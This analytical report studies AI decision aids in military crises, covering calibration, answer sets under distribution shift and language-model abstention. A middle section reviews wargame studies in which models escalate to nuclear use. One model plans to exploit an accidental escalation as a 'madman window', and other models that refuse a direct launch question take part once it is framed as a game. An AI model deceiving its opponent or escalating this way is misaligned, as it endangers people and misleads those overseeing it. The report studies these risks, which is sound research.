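Cold War procedures handled crises much more crudely. The *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quotes Bruce Blair as saying that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two of them justified a "high-confidence assessment". High tension and one false sensor warning could therefore produce high confidence in an attack to which the table gives a 4.6 per cent chance. Because NORAD feared sabotage and jamming, it also treated an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a positive sign of attack.

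Tension is a good reason to raise the estimated probability of an attack, but it is not evidence of whether a particular sensor is working. If officers treat tension as a second sensor, they lose the protection that a real one provides. They may be drawn to do so because it is faster, and a missile from a nearby submarine leaves leaders almost no time to decide. The model in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) assumes that the United States and Russia require evidence from both satellites and radars in calm periods, but from only one of them in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that analysts dispute whether this is true, and that governments may deliberately encourage the uncertainty.

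### How quickly a track goes out of date

A track is an aid's record of where an object is and how it is moving. When the updates stop, the aid can project the track forward, but the error grows. Suppose a radar measures a lorry's position to within 50 metres and its speed to within 10 metres per second. If the two errors are unrelated and the lorry keeps going at a steady speed in the same direction, the typical error after *t* seconds is

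√(50² + (10*t*)²) metres

After a minute this gives about 600 metres, nearly all from the speed error. The table also assumes one similar lorry per square kilometre.

| Time since last update | Typical position error | Similar lorries within that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 50 m | 0.01 |
| 10 seconds | 110 m | 0.04 |
| 1 minute | 600 m | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 m | 28 |

The lorry's identity therefore becomes doubtful along with its position. If the link comes back after a minute and the aid finds a lorry 400 metres from the expected place, it has only weak grounds for giving that lorry the old label. The calculation also understates the uncertainty, because a driver who hears a drone may turn off the road.

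Records of fixed objects need dates too, though they go out of date more slowly. If one building in fifty changes its use each year, a ten-year-old record of a building's use will still be right about 82 per cent of the time. That may be good enough for planning a route, but the school in Minab shows the harm an out-of-date record can do when it supports a strike. An aid needs a separate rate of ageing for each kind of fact, and somebody has to estimate those rates from past records.

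### Calibration and unfamiliar data

All of these calculations need trustworthy probabilities as inputs. An aid is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 out of every 100 vehicles it labels "tank, 90 per cent" really are tanks. Good calibration alone does not make an aid useful. If 30 per cent of the vehicles in an area are tanks, an aid could label every vehicle "tank, 30 per cent" and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell the tanks from the other vehicles.

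Engineers can check calibration for vehicles because they have thousands of examples, but they cannot do this for the probability of a nuclear attack. CSET draws a related distinction between predictions based on physical laws, such as a missile's path after its engine stops, and predictions that involve people, which have no accurate models and little direct data behind them.

*AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making*, an article in Mobility Engineering Technology, describes a calibration method from US Army researchers. It trains neural networks to report high confidence only when they are right, even when an enemy has cut links or corrupted sensors. The article explains the goal and general approach but gives no error rates.

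The main obstacle is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. A model trained on summer photographs of clean tanks may encounter muddy ones in snow. The problem is worse in war because data is scarce, and deception and sensor placement skew what exists. Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022) repeat a description of such data as "dinky, dirty, dynamic, and deceptive" in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*.

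### Answer sets with a promised error rate

Conformal prediction is a popular way to add a guarantee to an existing model without retraining it. The aid gives a set of answers instead of one, and the set is guaranteed to contain the right answer, say, 90 per cent of the time.

To set this up for a vehicle classifier, engineers take 99 labelled pictures that the model has not seen. They score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label, so a high score means a bad mistake. They then sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 90th as the threshold. In general, for *n* pictures and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

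Suppose the threshold is 0.85. The aid then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives a new picture 55 per cent for a tank, 30 per cent for a lorry and 10 per cent for a bus, the aid reports "tank or lorry". An operator may find that annoying, but it reflects the model's uncertainty better than "tank" alone.

The guarantee works because the new picture's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the sorted scores, so it has a 90 per cent chance of falling in the first 90. This requires the old and new pictures to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the answer sets will be larger.

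This assumption fails in war for several reasons. Seasons and equipment change. A thousand frames from one flight are so alike that they may provide little more information than one. The enemy also chooses what to show the camera, which is harder to correct for than a change in conditions such as snow. A 90 per cent guarantee allows for failure in 10 per cent of cases, and an enemy who discovers which disguises cause those failures can use those disguises every time.

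### What happened to the guarantees in tests

The clearest recent measurements come from outside the military. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) tests a model that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a picture. The model's thresholds were set with computer-generated images so that its answer sets would contain the truth 90 per cent of the time. On photographs of a laboratory mock-up, the sets contained the truth for 80.4 per cent of those taken in soft light and 66.0 per cent of those taken in harsh, direct light.

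Some failures were visible because no position fitted all the constraints, so the set of possible positions was empty. But in harsh light, 18.1 per cent of the photographs produced a set that looked normal and did not contain the true position, so an operator would have had no sign of the error.

The results also varied strangely with the accuracy the method was meant to guarantee. At 95 per cent it met the guarantee on both kinds of photograph, but at 70 per cent it was right for only 10.4 per cent of the photographs in soft light and 1.5 per cent of those in harsh light. A contractor who tested only the 95 per cent setting would have reported that the method worked.

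Chenni and colleagues repaired much of the damage by using AI to restyle the computer-generated images to look like the photographs, then setting the thresholds again. At the 90 per cent setting, the sets now contained the truth more than 92 per cent of the time, and undetected failures fell to about 3 per cent. But the answers became much vaguer. In two example pictures, the circles showing the possible position of a point on the spacecraft grew from a radius of about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The repair also needed unlabelled photographs from the same conditions as the test, which an army may not have on the first day of a war.

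A broader comparison suggests that choosing another method would not solve the problem. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 12 methods on seven sets of engineering data, aiming for ranges that contained the true value 95 per cent of the time. On familiar data, the conformal methods' ranges did so at least 94.6 per cent of the time. Under the most severe shifts, such as concrete older than any in the training data, the 11 methods that always gave an answer averaged between 40 and 75 per cent.

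The twelfth method could decline to answer, and did so 85 per cent of the time under the severe shifts. Declining is sensible when a method has no relevant data, but a commander might get nothing from it for days. Even when it did answer, it was not fully reliable. On the concrete data, its few answers contained the truth only 67 per cent of the time. Lawal and colleagues also found that tuning the methods on familiar data did not predict any improvement under severe shift, so an aid's problems may be hard to fix in peacetime.

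*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports tests of five models that predict kidney disease. Four met a 90 per cent target on patients from the original dataset, but all five fell below 30 per cent on patients from another.

Averages can hide a smaller shift. One test in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) mixed 90 per cent familiar images with 10 per cent altered ones. The standard method still met its overall target of 90 per cent but fell short on the images where the model was least reliable. If nine out of ten vehicles on a road are ordinary lorries, an aid can meet its overall target while regularly misidentifying the ambulances.

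### When a language model lacks a fact

When a familiar kind of question lacks one essential fact, a language model should decline to answer and say what is missing. For example, an aid that has to schedule pilots but does not have their weapon qualifications on record should ask for the squadron's file.

Models have often answered questions even when they lacked the information to do so. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were not much better at abstaining than smaller ones. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions to almost no correct abstentions on MediQ, a medical set. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct answer from medical questions and offered "insufficient information" as an option. The best model, GPT-4o, chose that option in 38.2 per cent of cases, although every other option was wrong.

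GPT-4o is an old model, but its age does not seem to be the whole explanation. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models tested in spring 2026 abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 per cent of questions with missing facts, though they did very well on complete questions. A model could detect that facts were missing while reasoning and still give a definite answer. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, improved both detection and abstention but did not close the gap between them. Newer models may do better, but someone would have to test them on military questions to find out.

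A refusal is also inadequate if it sends people after the wrong information. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics question with an undefined variable, *y*. One response invents an answer, another declines but asks for something irrelevant, and a good one asks for the definition of *y*. The paper also cites earlier findings that encouraging models to abstain made their remaining answers more accurate but reduced the total number of correct answers.

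Ordinary software can do much of this work. Before a question reaches the language model, the software can check whether a required field is empty or a record is too old, and block the question if so. These checks won't catch a missing fact that nobody thought to list, such as the collapse of a bridge an hour ago.

### Showing uncertainty to a commander

A good probability is of little use if the commander never sees it. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested two ways of showing an AI system's confidence in its identification of a target. Participants watched a simulated battle on a military map display, which showed the probabilities either in permanent labels or only when the user moved the pointer over a dot. The permanent labels gave users the best understanding of the situation and ensured that they read the probabilities.

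The study is modest evidence because it had few participants and compared only two designs. But it fits the Vincennes case, where the altitude that contradicted the crew's fears was available only on small readouts. Permanent labels could clutter a screen with 300 vehicles, and the experiment doesn't establish how to choose which labels to show.

A percentage alone also omits the factors most likely to make it wrong. "Launcher, 90 per cent" might rest on one photograph from yesterday or on three independent sensors a minute ago. A more useful label would read "launcher, last seen 6 minutes ago, now within about 4 km, two reports from one source". It takes longer to read, but it shows the commander what to check. For plans, Hung and colleagues suggest that an aid might do better to show a range of nearly equal options than a single "optimal" one, because small errors in the data can change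 which option is best.

The map experiment paused the battle at each decision point while the researchers assessed what users had understood. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute in total, while the battle continued. A label that works well during a pause therefore still needs testing under that time limit.

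## How do AI advisers and the people using them behave in crisis experiments?

Language models in simulated crises have ranged from almost never using nuclear weapons to almost always using them, depending largely on how researchers set up the test. In one of three 2026 studies that included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, while in another it launched in at least 93 per cent of runs under every condition. Fewer experiments have tested people who receive AI advice, but they suggest that users can trust a machine too much or too little, depending partly on how much they know about AI.

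### The first wargames, 2024

In a wargame, players make the decisions of leaders or commanders in an imaginary conflict. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame in which language models controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models, running each ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. Each day, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions. The 27 options included waiting, peace talks, disarmament, invasion and nuclear attack.

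All five models tended to build up their armed forces, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and 7 per cent of those of GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack in any scenario.

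The study's main measure, an escalation score, makes the models look more warlike than their counts of violent actions do. Forming an alliance or sharing intelligence added 4 points, while opening peace talks subtracted only 2, so a country that formed an alliance and opened peace talks still scored above zero. GPT-4 averaged 9.78 in the neutral scenario without taking any violent action.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise an American president during a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams in 80 games for each version of the set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only 10 and 9. All three models were more inclined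 than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let a new AI weapon do the targeting.

Details of the set-up changed the results in ways that would have been hard to predict. When a model wrote out a discussion among its imaginary advisers before deciding, it chose more aggressive actions and was less likely to hold fire until the president approved, the game's closest equivalent to asking a superior. Giving GPT-3.5 the president's priorities made it more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, although one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference.

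Both studies made the models choose from a list. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, 2024) used a version of the same Taiwan crisis but let five models answer in their own words. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt, repeated this 20 times for each model, and scored how much the answers differed in meaning. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. Replacing words with synonyms typically gives a score of 0.08, and changing a text's meaning gives 0.37.

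Each of the five models gave answers that differed in substance. In one pair of answers, which scored 0.73, GPT-4 first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. In the second answer, it recommended speeding up the delivery of automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the advice, even when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' word choice.

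A crisis may have several reasonable responses, so an AI adviser that gives different answers to the same request is not necessarily giving bad advice. But an officer who asks once sees only one answer, with no sign that a second request might produce another.

### Payne's nuclear crises

The models in those three studies are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

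At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Three times, a model reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. The mildest action a model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

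In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and never won against another model. With a deadline, it crossed the nuclear threshold in every game and won 75 per cent of them. Payne suspects that training gave the model a high threshold for escalation that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Even so, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have concluded that it was a cautious adviser.

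The accident rule is the closest the study comes to a failure of communication. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of landing one to three steps higher on the ladder than intended, and only the side that took it knew this was an accident. That side could have tried to explain, since both sides issued a public statement every turn, but Payne quotes models that planned to exploit the misunderstanding instead. GPT-5.2 reasoned that its own accident "provides a 'madman' window", because the opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably.

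The game's rules encouraged such behaviour. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won, regardless of how many people survived.

### Why the 2026 results differ so much

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a game that rewarded launching even more strongly. A model advised a fictional nuclear power in the last round of a contest with an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds were fixed. The model could pass, choose one of several steps short of nuclear war, or launch, which guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The prompt stated that the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians. Touchent ran the game 30 times for each combination of nine models, four languages and three starting positions.

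Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language, even when their side was already winning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less likely to launch. When its side was winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. A further test suggested that the language of its reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, even though the prompt was already in English.

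Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the question was framed as a move in an academic game.

The low figures come from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, the company with the Thunderforge contract. They had eight models answer 9,514 prompts five times each, producing about 380,000 answers. In the half of the underlying scenarios that concerned escalation, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and had five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

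Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of these answers, but made nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of prompts the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

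Part of the gap between this study and Payne's comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average and both sides chose an action each turn, which makes about 31 decisions a game. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap, up to the 95 per cent in Payne's games, probably comes from the growing hostility within each game and from rules that rewarded the more forceful side. A low rate of dangerous advice on single questions is therefore weak evidence that an aid would be safe in a crisis, when officers would consult it hundreds of times.

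### Could the models wait, ask or notice a gap?

The table compares the six studies on the features that matter most for an adviser with poor information.

| Study | Ways to hold back or ask | What the model could not see | What changed its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Wait, send messages, open peace talks, disarm | Other countries' private messages and current moves | Choice of model; design of the prompt |
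| Lamparth and colleagues | Hold fire, including until the president approves | Anything beyond a fixed briefing | Simulated discussion; the president's priorities |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Anything it could write, including a question | Anything beyond a fixed briefing | Rewording; hiding the countries' names usually had no effect |
| Payne | Concede, surrender or return to the starting position | The opponent's current move, and whether its last one was an accident | Deadlines |
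| Touchent | Pass, or stop short of a launch | Nothing that affected the outcome | Language of reasoning; which side was winning |
| Jensen and colleagues | No escalation, but no option to request information | Anything beyond a short scenario | The country it advised; for three models, sentences stressing a threat to survival and a possible nuclear strike |

Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution against calling this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample of answers they read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

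All six studies kept communications working. *WARBENCH* (2026) comes closer to the conditions in a jammed headquarters because it removes pieces of information from 136 military scenarios. Every model's decisions got sharply worse, and faster than the amount of missing information alone would suggest. The models simplified the problem by relying on the most basic figures they still had, and they could be confident in the resulting flawed plans. Contradictory intelligence did more damage than missing intelligence. One model scored 0.74 out of 1 with 40 per cent of the information missing, but much less with an equivalent amount of contradiction.

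This fits the results on medical and mathematical questions, where models often answered even when they lacked an essential fact. It also suggests that an enemy would gain more by planting false reports in an aid's data than by blocking true ones.

*Age of LLM* (2026) hides the opponent instead of removing facts. In it, 15 models play a strategy game in which each side sees only part of the map, so a model has to plan around an opponent it cannot see. The map also changes at random between matches, so a model cannot rely on a memorised solution. This is closer to a commander's problem than a fixed briefing is, but it tests how well a model plays, not how it would advise a person.

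### The defenders' replies

Supporters of AI advisers can point out that the models' worst behaviour is often easy to change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical measures to an earlier study's wargame design and substantially reduced escalation. It concludes that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

This is good evidence that language models are not bound to escalate, but it is less reassuring about their use in a real headquarters. If a few sentences can make a model less likely to escalate, a deadline or a hastily written prompt may undo the effect, and staff officers in a crisis will write many hasty prompts.

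Jensen and colleagues tested whether the experiments had forced models into choices they would not otherwise have made by repeating some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others. They mostly proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one of the 40 alternatives included a nuclear element. But in four of the twelve cases where coders judged that an alternative differed from the model's usual answer, the alternative was more forceful, so a freer choice did not always produce gentler advice.

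People escalate too, so a fair assessment of AI advisers also needs a comparison with people. In the Taiwan wargame, the president used the AI weapon between the two moves, and it accidentally killed Chinese militia members. Among human teams that had taken de-escalatory steps in the first move, about 65 per cent took aggressive ones in the second. The figure was 73 per cent for GPT-4 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o, with wide margins of error. Rivera and colleagues report that people in comparable wargames tend to be more cautious than their models were, but *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons in realistic simulations remain scarce. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the AI answers, so nobody knows whether experts would agree with themselves more than 43 per cent of the time.

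None of these experiments tested an aid as a military would use it, which is the hardest objection to answer. A fielded aid has its own instructions, documents and software tools, and a person reviews what it proposes. US Central Command used Claude through Maven during the war with Iran. Five of the six studies in the table included versions of Claude, but without Maven's data or users. The stakes were imaginary, and the other side was either a script or another language model. Newer models may also recognise that they are being tested. Because of these differences, the published results could overstate or understate the danger.

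GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the best models available early in 2026, but their developers have since released much more capable ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. None of the studies described here covers the newer models, and the older results don't show a trend to extrapolate because each study used a different game. Better reasoning should help a model notice that a report is out of date, but it would not by itself stop a model from launching in a game like Touchent's, where launching was the winning move.

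### When people receive the advice

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. An AI adviser would therefore do most of its good or harm by influencing the person who reads its advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. A user may act on bad advice or overlook a danger because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice too readily, often after seeing it make a mistake. The Patriot crew that accepted the missile symbol on its screen may have shown automation bias, although the crew had little time to check.

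In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

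If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could leave them more trusting than no course would. But the participants were members of the public, who had no military training and faced no danger if they were wrong.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited. Its experiment compares future officers at the US Military Academy with members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups identify targets with help from an algorithm or a human analyst, so the researchers can separate trust in machines from trust in advice generally. Cadets represent the users of military aids better than the public does, but most have not yet relied on such an aid in combat.

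In the Taiwan wargame, which involved more experienced people, Lamparth and colleagues told some expert teams that the new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate. Neither the stated accuracy nor information about how well the crew had trained significantly changed the rules the teams recommended for using the weapon. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result gives designers reason to doubt that a confidence figure on a screen will change what a commander does.

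*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that operators may rely most on decision aids when they face uncertainty, time pressure and incomplete knowledge. If *WARBENCH* is right, the models' advice also deteriorates fastest under these conditions. An officer who has lost contact with headquarters has fewer people to ask for a second opinion, and so is less likely to discover that the advice is bad.

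### Frequent warnings and frequent refusals

People who hear many false or unimportant alarms can begin to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. James Bliss and colleagues measured this in a 1995 laboratory experiment with alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rates to those odds, so people whose alarms were genuine a quarter of the time responded to about a quarter of them.

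Responding to warnings only as often as they prove real performs badly, even though it looks sensible. If 25 of an aid's 100 warnings are real and a crew that cannot tell them apart responds to 25 at random, it will on average respond to about 6 real attacks and ignore 19. Responding to every warning would catch all 25 but add 75 unnecessary responses, which is worthwhile if the response is to start an engine but disastrous if it is to fire a missile.

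Daily link problems may have dulled the Reaper crew at Kanoya to the warning beep. Strategic Air Command, by contrast, alerted its bombers again three days after the false alarm of 3 June 1980 because its instructions required it. Strict procedures can prevent alarm fatigue, but they also make people repeat a mistake they already understand.

Users might similarly lose patience with an aid that often declines to give advice. Alarm experiments are only a rough guide, because an alarm signals that the user should act, while a refusal leaves the user to decide without help. Some users would learn to work without the aid. Others might rephrase the question until they got an answer, and the wargame studies show how easily new wording changes the answer.

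War makes this problem worse. An aid with good data will seldom need to refuse a request during peacetime exercises, so crews will get used to receiving an answer. When jamming begins, it may refuse one request after another, when crews have never practised without its help and have the least time to learn.

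## Should an aid default to restraint when it is uncertain?

An uncertain aid should default to restraint when the effects of using force can't be undone and force isn't urgently needed. It should not hold back warnings, shelter alarms or, in most cases, last-ditch defence. How sure it needs to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and on whether better evidence could arrive in time. The most serious objection is that an enemy who knows the rule could keep a unit from firing by jamming its links.

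### Five kinds of restraint

"Restraint" can mean at least five different instructions. Suppose a ship has lost contact with headquarters, and its radar picks up an object about a minute away that could be a missile or a small aircraft.

| Default | What the aid does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Report without recommending | Shows the object's speed, height and course, and which data is missing | The crew has a minute to work out what it means |
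| Seek more data | Queries the object's transponder and points a second radar at it | The transmissions reveal the ship's position |
| Take reversible protective steps | Sounds the alarm, turns the ship and readies the guns | The other side sees the preparations and makes its own |
| Hold fire | Keeps the weapons from firing | A real missile hits the ship |
| Abort | Breaks off an attack already under way, such as a helicopter's attack on a nearby boat | The boat escapes or attacks |

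These defaults can conflict. To seek more data, a ship has to transmit, when staying silent may be its best protection. A drone that hasn't confirmed its target has to stay close to look again, but aborting sends it home, where it can't collect more data on the target. A missile already in flight can't hold fire. It can only turn away or destroy itself, and its designers must decide beforehand where the wreckage may fall. A specification that reads only "exercise restraint when in doubt" leaves all these choices open.

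It can also be hard to tell where preparation ends and force begins. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes how a Patriot battery shot down the US Navy F/A-18 in April 2003. After the loss of the British Tornado, the Army had put Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. A director then ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system engaged automatically. The hold-fire rule failed because the director wrongly thought that readying the launchers was reversible.

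### The cost threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real. *F* is the added loss from using force on a false alarm, and *M* is the added loss from holding back during a real attack. Both exclude losses that would occur whether or not force is used.

| | Attack is real | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Use force | 0 | *F* |
| Hold back | *M* | 0 |

Using force has an average added loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, and holding back has one of *pM*. Force is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

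*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

This is a standard rule in machine learning. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) scales the two costs to add up to 1, so the threshold equals the cost of a false alarm.

Suppose an aid finds what may be a missile launcher beside a block of flats, and it shows no sign of firing. A mistaken strike could kill dozens of people, while a delay probably means only that someone has to find the launcher again. If the harm from a mistaken strike (*F*) is 100 times the harm from a delay (*M*), a strike is justified only if the probability that the object is a launcher is above 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

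Suppose that a missile seems to be heading for a ship in an area closed to all aircraft. Firing at nothing wastes an interceptor, but failing to fire at a real missile could kill many people. If the harm from failing to fire (*M*) is 20 times the harm from firing at nothing (*F*), the probability threshold for firing is 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

These thresholds are far apart. In the earlier example of a month-long crisis, a warning from one sensor, at 4.6 per cent, would almost meet the ship's threshold. Warnings from two sensors with unrelated errors, at 98 per cent, would still fall below the threshold for the strike beside the flats.

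Self-defence does not always justify a low threshold. Suppose an aircraft near a ship is either an airliner with 290 people aboard or an attacker that would kill 30 sailors on average if the ship held fire. The threshold is then 290/320, or about 91 per cent. This calculation weights every life equally, which a captain responsible for a crew may not accept. Anyone who uses the formula has to state how they value each side's losses, though this doesn't settle the disagreement.

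High thresholds also require very good calibration. An aid that reports 99.5 per cent confidence but is right only 97 per cent of the time makes six times as many mistakes as its figure implies. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that software doesn't need the exact probability, only whether it is above the threshold. With a threshold of 80 per cent, for example, probabilities of 88 and 96 per cent lead to the same decision. This helps less when the threshold is 99 per cent, because engineers would need hundreds of realistic test cases to tell an aid that is right 98 per cent of the time from one that is right 99.5 per cent.

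### When to wait and when to abstain

The threshold applies when the crew must decide now, but waiting may bring better evidence. Suppose *F* is 100, *M* is 50 and the chance of a real attack is 60 per cent. The threshold is 67 per cent, so the crew should hold fire, at an average loss of 30. A new radar reading, due in 20 seconds, will classify the object correctly nine times out of ten. If it indicates an attack, the probability rises to 93 per cent and the crew fires. If it does not, the probability falls to 14 per cent and the crew holds fire. Waiting for the reading cuts the average loss from 30 to 7.

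Waiting is therefore worth up to 23 points, less any harm from the delay. It is worth nothing if the missile arrives in 15 seconds, if the new reading comes from the same faulty radar and repeats its error, or if no possible reading would change the decision.

A crew that holds fire can usually still fire later, whereas firing is irreversible. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open option value. It favours restraint, but only while the crew and its weapons are likely to survive the wait.

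An aid can also abstain and leave the decision to a person, but that takes the person's time and attention. Chow's rule, published in 1970, covers the case where both kinds of error are equally bad. If an error has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a penalty of *c*, which must be less than 0.5, the aid should abstain unless its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the aid should abstain whenever the chance of an attack is between 20 and 80 per cent.

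*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) notes that the two limits are not symmetrical when the errors carry different losses. If abstaining carries a loss of *A*, it is better than holding fire when *A* is less than *pM*, and better than firing when *A* is less than (1 − *p*)*F*, so the aid should abstain when *p* lies between *A*/*M* and 1 − *A*/*F*.

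Suppose *F* is 100 and *M* is 20. If a rested officer with separate data can take over, *A* might be 2, and the aid should abstain between 10 and 98 per cent. If the crew is exhausted and has half a minute, *A* might be 10, and the range shrinks to 50 to 90 per cent. Once *A* exceeds about 17, the aid should always recommend something. Degraded communications make an aid unsure more often, and they can also raise *A* by making it harder to hand the problem to someone else.

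These rules work only if the aid can detect its own uncertainty, and current language models are poor at this. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all the reasoning models it tested were worse than people at abstaining. They also had a larger gap between answering and abstaining performance than versions of the same models without the reasoning training. *AbstentionBench* likewise found that training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at abstaining, although carefully written instructions helped. Designers should therefore not rely on a model to report its own uncertainty. The ordinary software that checks for missing or old data could also trigger restraint when too few separate sensors support a conclusion.

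### The case for restraint

The legal scholar Adil Haque argues that mistakenly killing an innocent person is morally worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one. On this view, the harm of a wrong attack deserves extra weight, which raises the threshold for attacking. But the dangerous person may go on to kill others, and those deaths are also irreversible. Irreversible harm is a good reason for restraint when the choice will still be open later, as with a parked launcher that a drone can watch overnight, but a much weaker reason when a missile is already on its way.

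Another argument for restraint is that units running the same software can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 batteries each have a 1 per cent chance of misreading a strange signal and firing. If their errors are independent, one battery will fire on average. If they all run the same program, there is a 99 per cent chance that none fires and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 do. Those 100 simultaneous launches could start a war, whereas a single mistaken launch might lead only to an apology.

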